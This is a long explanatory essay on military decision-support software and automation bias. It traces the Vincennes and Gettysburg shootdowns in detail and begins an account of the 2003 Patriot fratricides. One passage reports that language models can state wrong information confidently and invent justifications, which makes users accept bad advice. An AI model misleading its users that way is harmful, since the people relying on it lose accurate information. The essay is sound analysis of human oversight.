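# Algorithmic decision support in military crises and the erosion of human judgment

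## What is military decision support, and how could it weaken human judgment?

Military decision support is software that gives a person information, scores or recommendations to use in making a decision. These decisions include how to identify a dot on a radar screen, which building to bomb, and whether to answer an attack with a larger one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a 2026 House of Representatives proposal covering systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force.

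With military decision support, a person formally makes the decision, whereas an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets on its own. The worry is that the software's output could determine that decision in practice. Such software predates current AI. Crews were supervising software of this kind when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, when Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003, and when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024.

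### From sensor to order

Air defense at sea is a compact example of the whole process. Suppose an aircraft leaves a coastal airfield and heads for a destroyer that carries Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) describes what happens next.

The ship's radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes. A single measurement gives little more than a position at one instant, so the software must work out which measurements come from the same object and join them into a track. Bath defines a track as the system's "sum total knowledge of an individual object": its position and velocity, its class (aircraft, missile, debris), its type and, where possible, whose side it is on. People do little at this stage beyond managing the sensors, but the software can already make mistakes. Each track should match one physical object,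 but this can fail when objects fly close together, when the radar updates slowly or when something maneuvers without warning. The software also smooths the measurements. Heavy smoothing steadies the estimated course, but the track may keep showing straight flight for a moment after the aircraft has begun to turn. If other ships share their tracks, the software must also reconcile data that arrive with different delays and follow different rules for numbering and labeling.

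The next step is identification. The evidence includes location, speed, course, electronic emissions and the reply to an IFF query (identification friend or foe, the radio exchange by which aircraft identify themselves). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two ways of identifying a track on Aegis. An operator can weigh the evidence and label the track friend, unknown or hostile. Or the crew can switch on "doctrine", the Navy's word for stored rules that label a track automatically when it meets set conditions. With doctrine, people exercise their judgment earlier, when they write the rules and when they activate them.

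The evidence for identifying a contact is often weak. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy," so an aircraft with a faulty radio would be labeled the same way as an attacking one.

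Once a track is labeled, the software compares its identity, type and motion with stored rules, ranks it against other threats and works out which weapons could stop it. In *The shield of the fleet*, an official Navy article, Watermolen (2025) writes that operators select a weapon system and the software calculates timing, intercept points and firing parameters. The commander, or an officer with the commander's authority, then decides whether to fire under the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against what a force may fire. After the order to fire, the software prepares the missile and helps guide it.

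All this may have to happen very quickly. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes. The officer who gives the order can still radio the aircraft, ask another ship's crew what they see, or wait. But the officer is judging from a summary, and by then every question except whether to give the order may have been settled by software or by rules set earlier.

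### From sorting contacts to nominating targets

Aegis and the Army's ground-based Patriot entered service in the 1980s. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) classifies both as air defenses that contain expert systems, which are programs that apply rules people wrote in advance. The rules can be bad, but in principle someone can read them and see why a track got its label. These systems also mostly sort aircraft that are already approaching.

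Recent systems gather information themselves. The best-known American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The military already uses it in every combatant command (its major headquarters), according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that software of this type takes in many kinds of data, generates findings for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that follow a decision, gives units a shared picture of the situation and connects directly to other military systems. For instance, once a person approves a target, Maven can pass the fire order to an artillery unit without anyone retyping it.

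*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined case in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual movement. It returns a ranked list that gives each target's sources, an estimate of likely civilian damage and a confidence score. The score is the system's rating of its own output and need not equal the probability that the output is correct. An analyst picks a target and requests strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already nearby. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra risk to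 civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

That last discussion involves real human judgment about a hard question, but it concerns only one entry on a list that software compiled. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Their example supports this, since nobody in it asks what the list left out or whether the intercepts and the posts concern the same vehicles.

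Language models, which generate text from patterns in very large bodies of writing, extend the software's use to planning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note reports that Maven includes Anthropic's model Claude. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, found companies demonstrating chat-style tools that identify enemy units, analyze intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to uncrewed vehicles. This breadth troubled them because users will push such a tool into tasks nobody has tested it for. Systems that learn from data also tend to fail when conditions differ from the training examples. They give the example of a model that learns to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston but may do badly on images of Germany. Users have no written rule they can check to see that this has happened.

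The US military is widening these uses. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that could give AI a larger role in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg (Amoussou, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, 2026). CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used AI in the war on Iran to prioritize targets and build strike packages.

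### Approval, veto and misplaced trust

In approval mode, often called "human in the loop", the system acts only if a person consents, while in veto mode, or "human on the loop", it acts unless a person stops it in time. Aegis and Patriot offer both. Kahn and colleagues describe one Aegis setting that identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must then fire manually, and another that fires on any threat meeting set conditions unless someone stops it. If the person is distracted, confused or slow, a system in approval mode won't fire even when the missile is real, while a system in veto mode will fire even when it has mistaken an airliner for a missile.

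The Pentagon uses roughly similar categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches approval mode to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and veto mode to its "operator-supervised" ones. The official definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous even though an operator can override them. US policy does not require approval mode, although many people believe it does (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The mode is often the user's choice rather than a property of the machine. For example, Just Security notes that the Altius drone's maker markets it for veto mode, though operators have reportedly had to approve each attack.

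A label like "human in the loop" can also mislead, because each step may be automated to a different degree. A crew may approve every launch by hand while the software identifies every track automatically. The crew then approves firing at a track labeled "hostile" without having helped decide that it was hostile.

Whether that matters depends on how well the person's trust matches the machine's accuracy. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and Kahn and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers because people believed a faulty accounting system, even though it was far more likely that the managers were honest. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Aegis has a setting that removes tracks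 from the display when they look like weather clutter, and a crew that never considers what has been removed could make this error.

Following a system's mistaken advice does not by itself prove automation bias. Someone who relies on a system that is right 98 times in 100 will also follow it the two times it is wrong, and may have had no better information. Showing bias requires evidence that the person trusted the system more than its record justified, or neglected available information that contradicted it.

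Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting machine advice because it comes from a machine, even though it is at least as good as the alternative. Kahn and colleagues describe a "bias against the automation" in the Navy's use of Aegis. Training and staffing favor the sailors' own decisions, and several qualified sailors may work on identifying a track even when the system could do it alone. This preference counts as algorithm aversion only if the software is at least as accurate as the sailors, since overruling a less accurate system is part of their job.

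### Identification, strike and escalation

"Did the machine make them more likely to shoot?" runs together three decisions that can come apart.

| Outcome | Question | Who usually answers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an identification | Is this contact what the label says it is? | Operators and watch officers | Seconds to minutes in air defense |
| Approving a strike | Should we use force against it, now, with this weapon? | A commander, often with a legal adviser | Seconds in air defense; a 72-hour planning cycle for preplanned air strikes |
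| Escalating a crisis | Should we raise the intensity or scope of the conflict? | Senior commanders and political leaders | Hours to weeks |

A captain can accept that a contact is a hostile fighter and still hold fire, because the pilot may only be testing the ship's reactions. A targeting officer can approve a strike in a war already under way without escalating it. A government can escalate without firing, by putting its missile forces on alert. One of these outcomes can also lead to another, as when a single wrong label leads to a strike that starts an unintended crisis.

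Identifying a target, deciding whether to strike it, and judging the risk of escalation are different problems, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. An identification is either right or wrong when someone makes it, so researchers can score it. A strike on a correctly identified target can still be wrong, because civilians are nearby or because a warning would have been enough. Escalation depends on what an opponent will do next, which no amount of data can fully settle. Probasco and colleagues compare this to a fair coin, where thousands of tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time but don't make the next toss any less uncertain.

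Trusting a machine too much can lead to either more or less use of force. An officer who believes labels too readily will fire on an airliner mislabeled as hostile and spare a bomber mislabeled as civilian. Evidence that people over-trust identifications therefore does not, by itself, show that they fire more often, and it is even weaker evidence that a cabinet with a weekend to think would widen a war.

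### Two opposed expectations

The case for decision support starts with the mistakes people make without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and note that errors persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Software does not tire or panic. It can notice a pattern that a tired analyst misses, and a frightened crew with a clearer picture has less reason to fire first. Better information can also stop an attack, as a revised estimate of civilian damage might in the imagined case above. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days, while humans still make the final decision. Commanders could use the time saved for checking.

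Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a fear raised at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that the time saved could go to more strikes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that people under time pressure can hardly verify the recommendations independently, and that analysts who stop doing the work themselves may lose the skill to spot a bad one. Another risk is false certainty. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement about the prospect of AI "eliminating uncertainty" in assessing a situation, which they consider impossible in most real settings. Language models may make the problem worse. According to a 2025 summary from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they can state wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept bad advice.

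The two views conflict less than they seem to, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a staff working alone misidentifies 5 targets in 100, and software misidentifies 2. A careful reviewer who catches half the software's errors reduces them to 1. A reviewer who approves everything leaves 2 errors, still fewer than the unaided staff would make, but contributes nothing. This is nominal control, in which a person formally decides but the decision does not depend on whether the software is right. If the software also raises the number of targets from 100 to 1,000 and the reviewer approves them all, the number of wrong targets rises from 5 to 20 even though the error rate falls from 5 percent to 2 percent.

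## How did two Aegis cruisers come to fire on aircraft that were not attacking?

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and destroyed one of them. Both ships used Aegis, and in both cases the captain himself decided to fire. The Navy investigated both shootdowns at length, so we can compare what the equipment displayed with what the crew believed.

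### The Vincennes before the airliner took off

The fullest official account of the first case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote it from testimony and the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded each track second by second and the buttons that many of the operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two closest advisers called up on their consoles.

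American warships had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark by mistake in May 1987, revised rules of engagement emphasized that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. In April 1988, Iranian jets took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, during a day of fighting with American ships. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. But Bandar Abbas was also a civilian airport. A regional order required crews to label tracks originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

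Captain Will Rogers, whose ship had never been in combat, had reorganized his team for the Gulf. He seated his most trusted air-defense officer beside him as an adviser and also assigned that officer to talk to headquarters by radio. The post of anti-air warfare coordinator, which would normally have provided a second check on the air picture, went to an officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, later wrote that this change had weakened the team under the stress of combat, but that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this from earlier training and drills.

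### Seven minutes

At 06:15 GMT on 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate Montgomery went after them, and when some of the boats turned toward the ships, Rogers asked for permission to shoot. Both ships opened fire at 06:43. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, and an operator labeled it "unknown assumed enemy" as the order required. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule at his console, which listed the flight for 06:20, but did not conclude that the track was an airliner. Regional headquarters had first sent its ships such a schedule only five days earlier.

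At 06:48 the cruiser's crew challenged an Iranian patrol plane 64 miles to the west. The plane's crew answered and promised to stay away. A minute later the cruiser sent the first warning to the unknown aircraft, and nobody answered.

The crew misidentified Flight 655 at 06:50. IFF equipment replies in numbered modes. All aircraft can use Mode III, but Mode II is military, and American intelligence had linked Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II. Yet the identification supervisor saw code 1100 on a small separate unit, the remote control indicator. This unit picked up replies from a chosen distance, which did not move with the selected aircraft unless the operator changed it by hand. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and then did not change the distance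 for almost 90 seconds, so the unit was still receiving replies from the airfield after the airliner had moved on. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied. Atmospheric conditions that day trapped radio waves near the surface and could have carried the signal to the ship.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Several people also believed they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report F-14s, although the operator there denied it. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display that the commanders watched. In the same minute, a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the command center.

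At 06:51 Rogers's adviser told the regional commander by radio that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the ship's identification and had to rely on it. Around the same time, an officer who had watched the track slowly climb jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

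When the aircraft reached 20 miles at 06:52, Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He ordered the crew to point a fire-control radar at it instead. A fighter pilot would probably notice that, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect it. But the tapes show that the crew did not get a radar assigned to the aircraft until after Rogers had turned the firing key.

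During the next minute the reports grew more alarming. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the rest of the team, used every gap on the voice circuit to report on the aircraft, and others understood him to say that it was descending and speeding up. Toward the end he was shouting. According to the tapes, the aircraft was climbing, from 11,230 feet at 16 miles away to 12,000 feet at 14 miles and 12,950 feet at 10 miles. Meanwhile the inexperienced anti-air warfare coordinator could not complete the firing sequence because he kept pressing "engage" when his console prompted him to select a weapon. Another operator pressed the button to request radar guidance for the missiles more than twenty times.

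Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 06:54:43. The airliner was eight miles away at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor. At 07:19 the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14.

The Vincennes and the frigate Sides had sent nine warnings. Five went out on a military distress frequency, where the regional command's briefing had told crews that commercial aircraft would not answer. The other four went out on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to be listening to it. Even a pilot who was listening might not have known the warnings were meant for him. They were addressed to an "unidentified aircraft" on a certain course and speed, and only the last, from the Sides, seems to have included a transponder code.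 The crew could not tell whether the pilots had ignored the warnings or had not heard them.

### Why a climbing aircraft became a descending one

The tactical information coordinator and three others on the Vincennes believed the aircraft had been descending. Fogarty could not reconcile this with the tapes, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who has settled on a story unconsciously bends new information to fit it. Once the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he would have expected it to dive. Fogarty described the coordinator's reports as "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

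The crew's experience had prepared them to believe this story. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only 2 were airliners. Those challenges were a poor guide to how common airliners were, as more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week.

Scenario fulfillment is a plausible explanation, but the specialists inferred it afterward from the mismatch between testimony and tapes. Fogarty also offered more ordinary explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitudes, or he may have swapped range and altitude when reading his display. At least one memory seems to come from after the missiles hit. A supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, and the wreck passed through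 that height 33 seconds after impact.

The Vincennes crew may also have confused track numbers. The ship first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. At 06:51 a British ship's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A minute later someone on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported that its "F-14" had been flying at 445 knots, although the tapes never showed the airliner flying much faster than 385. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out someone looking up the old number. The similar speeds could still be a coincidence, and nothing directly connects that lookup to the reports of a descent.

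Whatever its cause, one person's mistake spread to the others because they did not check it. Rogers relied on his adviser, who relied on the tactical information coordinator. Fogarty thought the information coordinator had taken on a leading role because he saw the anti-air warfare coordinator as a weak and inexperienced leader. Crist noted in his endorsement of the report that the adviser could have seen the rising altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He trusted his colleagues when he should have relied more on the equipment, so his error was not automation bias. Fogarty recommended research on stress in ships of this kind, and the Navy later funded a program on decision making under stress.

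### Would accurate reports have saved the airliner?

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that correcting the errors probably would not have changed the decision to fire. He reasoned in his endorsement that without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way. The Mode II signal was not crucial either, since an attacker could send Mode III or nothing, as Iranian F-4s had done in April. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have come down to attack. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

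Crowe put more weight on circumstances that Rogers could neither control nor discount. The ship was already fighting gunboats, and an unknown aircraft from a partly military airfield was flying straight toward it without answering warnings. Rogers learned of the possible threat less than five minutes before he had to decide whether to fire. Waiting was dangerous because the ship's defensive missiles became less effective inside about ten miles. Crowe concluded that Iran bore the principal responsibility for letting an airliner fly into the fighting. Fogarty also found no culpable conduct by any American.

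Crist agreed that Rogers had made the right decision on the facts he had been given, but disagreed about the errors, writing that the last report of a rapid descent toward the ship "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's opinions are also hard to reconcile with Crowe's. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the combat system.

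Crist's view fits Rogers's behavior better. Rogers accepted that the contact was an F-14 and had permission to shoot it at 20 miles, but he waited because one piece of evidence, the radar signals, was missing. He was still responding to evidence after accepting the identification. A report of a climbing aircraft sending only Mode III would plausibly have made him hesitate again, but it is impossible to know whether he would have hesitated long enough.

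If Crowe was right, though, the implication is worse for decision support, because a default label, a course toward the ship and unanswered radio calls would have been enough to justify firing, and hardly anything the equipment could measure would have changed the result. In that case, changing the default label might have helped, but improving the display would not have. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that labeled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

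Some of the crew of the frigate Sides thought that the track was an airliner, and her captain judged that it was no threat. He also considered an F-14's ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and past experience. His decision is hard to compare with Rogers's because the aircraft was not flying toward the Sides and the frigate was not in a gunfight, so a mistake would have been less dangerous for him.

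### Did Aegis identify the aircraft correctly?

Aegis measured the aircraft's movement accurately but did not identify it as an airliner, so the common description of the Vincennes as a case in which the computer was right and the humans overruled it is only partly true. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. An automatic identification rule was switched on that morning, but it applied to objects flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least about three times the airliner's speed.

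| Question | What the system held | Where the crew could see it | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of aircraft is it? | No measurement; an operator added the tag "F-14" | The tag was on a large screen | F-14 |
| What is its IFF reply? | Mode III, code 6760 | Individual consoles; the separate indicator could also pick up other aircraft | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Is it climbing? | Yes, continuously | Altitude was on individual consoles, but not on the large screens | No, it is descending |
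| Is it speeding up? | Yes, to about 385 knots | Large screens and individual consoles | Yes |

The commanders' main source of information was a row of four large screens, each 42 inches square. They could show a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude in real time. For altitude, someone had to select the track on a console and read a small block of text. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists altitude among the contents of that text, but not rate of climb, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them. Rogers did not normally use his own readout because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. He was watching the gunboats on his large screen.

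The separate IFF indicator made things worse because it could display a reply that belonged to something other than the selected aircraft, whereas the main system tied each reply to a particular track. Both showed real signals, but the equipment did not clearly show the supervisor that his reading came from the airfield rather than the aircraft he had selected. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the listening distance follow the selected track.

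Once an operator had typed "F-14", the system displayed that too. Crist wrote that entering the aircraft as an F-14 produced a "positive, authoritative identification". Anyone who checked the large screen for confirmation would have seen a colleague's guess beside accurate data from one of the world's best radars, and would have needed to know which parts came from the computer before relying on them.

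Crowe accepted that Aegis had performed as designed, but after seeing a partial reconstruction he thought the design could be improved. He recommended putting vital data on the large screens, perhaps including the word "ascending" or "descending", so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays.

### Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The Gettysburg had much newer equipment. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reported that the ship was the first of its class to undergo a deep modernization, which included major upgrades to its air defenses. It was responsible for the air defense of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking shipping and warships in the Red Sea.

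The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many of its conclusions redacted, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The investigators described the Gettysburg as poorly connected to the rest of its strike group. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, and it took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on 21 December. One strike group official complained that their joint training had consisted of ticking off items, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

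The ship's systems for identifying friendly aircraft were also failing. Besides answering IFF queries, a friendly aircraft normally reports its position over Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks, dropping out repeatedly. The IFF system sometimes displayed old information, failed to display replies in one of its modes, or did not match replies to tracks from other sensors. Several sailors who stood watch at the ship's consoles told investigators that these problems were frequent. Yet the sailors on watch that night did not know that IFF was not working, because reports of the faults had not gone properly up the chain of command.

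The carrier launched its strikes at around 5 p.m. Link 16 went down an hour later and stayed down until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. The cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored full coverage only shortly before the shooting. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Some radio messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

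Early on 22 December, local time, Super Hornet fighters were still approaching the carrier in the Red Sea. Two were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, the cruiser fired one missile at each. The first crew saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second crew switched on their afterburners and waited a moment longer, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser had targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

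The strike group's lawyer was among the first to notice a mistake when he saw friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile. Then a voice came over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. An order could not have saved the first aircraft, and it would have had to come at once to protect the second, because the shots were barely a minute apart. Most of the delay came after the ship had fired both missiles. But during that time nobody told the ship to stop, even though it was mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles and had already fired at a second jet. Task & Purpose reports that investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have intervened before the second shot.

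### Was this automation bias?

Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They blamed Hodges most, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025.

Investigators wrote that the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. A hypothetical example shows why this was so dangerous. Suppose a working IFF system picks up a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly jets, while a cruise missile never replies. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, which makes it strong evidence of a missile. If a fault causes the system to miss 40 of every 100 friendly jets, a missing reply is only two and a half times as likely from a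 missile. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that does not know about the fault will treat weak evidence as strong, even if it reasons perfectly from what it can see.

So some of the watchstanders may have trusted the equipment reasonably, given what they had been told. The case for automation bias is stronger for the captain. The investigators judged his decision wrong against the "totality of information available" to him, and thought he could have understood the ship's defects and compensated for them. That would fit the strict definition of automation bias, but the redactions make it hard to tell exactly which evidence he neglected. It is also unclear whether software or a person first classified the jets as cruise missiles.

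The Navy's public explanation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people did not speak up firmly enough to correct a mistake. It does not mention the faulty equipment. Senior officers were more open about it when they briefed reporters. TWZ reports that one said the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives.

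These faults affect who is to blame. Better training might have led the crew to doubt what they saw, but it would not have repaired the software. Other ships had the same problem without shooting down their own aircraft, so the software cannot be the whole explanation either. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

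### Opposite errors with similar results

The data on the Vincennes were largely sound, but the crew misread them or did not look, whereas the Gettysburg's crew trusted a faulty picture. The contrast isn't perfect, since the Vincennes also had a badly designed IFF indicator and the Gettysburg's crew also missed warning signs, but it is strong enough to make simple advice about trust useless. A captain who believed his instruments over his colleagues would have had a good chance of sparing Flight 655, but the same habit on the Gettysburg would have made the mistake more likely.

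The remedies differ too. The Vincennes's crew needed the altitude and its trend displayed where the commanders were already looking, and someone assigned to check spoken reports against the data. The Gettysburg's crew needed to know how well their equipment was working. A display that marks an aircraft "unknown" is much more informative if it also warns that IFF has been failing to show friendly replies.

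Even so, both crews took silence as a sign of hostility. Rogers's crew counted an unanswered radio warning against the airliner without knowing whether the pilots had heard it. The Gettysburg's crew did the same with a missing electronic signal, not knowing that their own equipment might have lost it. In both cases a recent threat made the hostile explanation seem natural, and people did not wait for better information about an unknown aircraft, although under the official label used on the Vincennes, "unknown" already meant "assumed enemy".

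Reasons for doubt also had little influence on the decisions to fire. On the Vincennes, someone said that the track might be an airliner, and the captain acknowledged it, but the remark did not lead to a check that might have settled the matter. On the Gettysburg, the people who needed to know about the IFF faults that night did not know about them. More staff in the command center would not have solved either problem unless their information could change the decision.

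Each captain thought he was defending his ship or group against an attack already under way, and neither was trying to escalate a conflict. The cases are therefore good evidence about how a mistaken identification can lead to a mistaken strike, but they provide little evidence about whether software makes commanders more willing to widen a war.

### Why friendly fire alone is not enough evidence

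Fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, can happen without any failure of decision support. On 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the fighters down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

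The shots reportedly came from a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, although "air defenses" might suggest a missile battery with a computer recommending targets. The pilot could have misread a display, followed a controller's instruction or misidentified the jets by eye, and these explanations would have very different implications for software. CENTCOM said in March that the cause was under investigation, and no official finding appears to have come out since.

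The loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 calls for the same caution. The pilot ejected safely. According to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, another American aircraft had targeted the F-16 incorrectly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is not yet clear whether anything hit the F-16 or what the other crew saw on their displays.

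To blame decision support for a case like this, investigators would need to know what the system displayed, whether it was accurate, and whether the person relied on it when there was good reason not to. The Vincennes tapes provide much of this information, the released findings on the Gettysburg provide some, and almost nothing is available so far for Kuwait. Even the well-documented cases cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators don't write comparable reports about crews that correctly decide not to fire.

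## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. Between those two accidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked onto his jet. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg each decided to fire, but a Patriot battery can launch without anyone making that decision, which is probably how the F/A-18C was lost.

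### What Patriot leaves to its crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers run the engagement. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), an officer identifies contacts and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires the missile. A battalion command center coordinates several batteries.

The computer classifies each track first. It recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF's inquiry into the first shootdown. The two labels that mattered in 2003 were tactical ballistic missile, a short-range rocket that falls steeply onto its target, and anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so flies straight at a targeted Patriot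 battery's radar. A friendly aircraft can fit either profile if its IFF is broken and it happens to fly a similar path.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system launches unless the crew vetoes it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's decisions before it launches. Patriot's engineers had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and radar contacts are easier to confuse.

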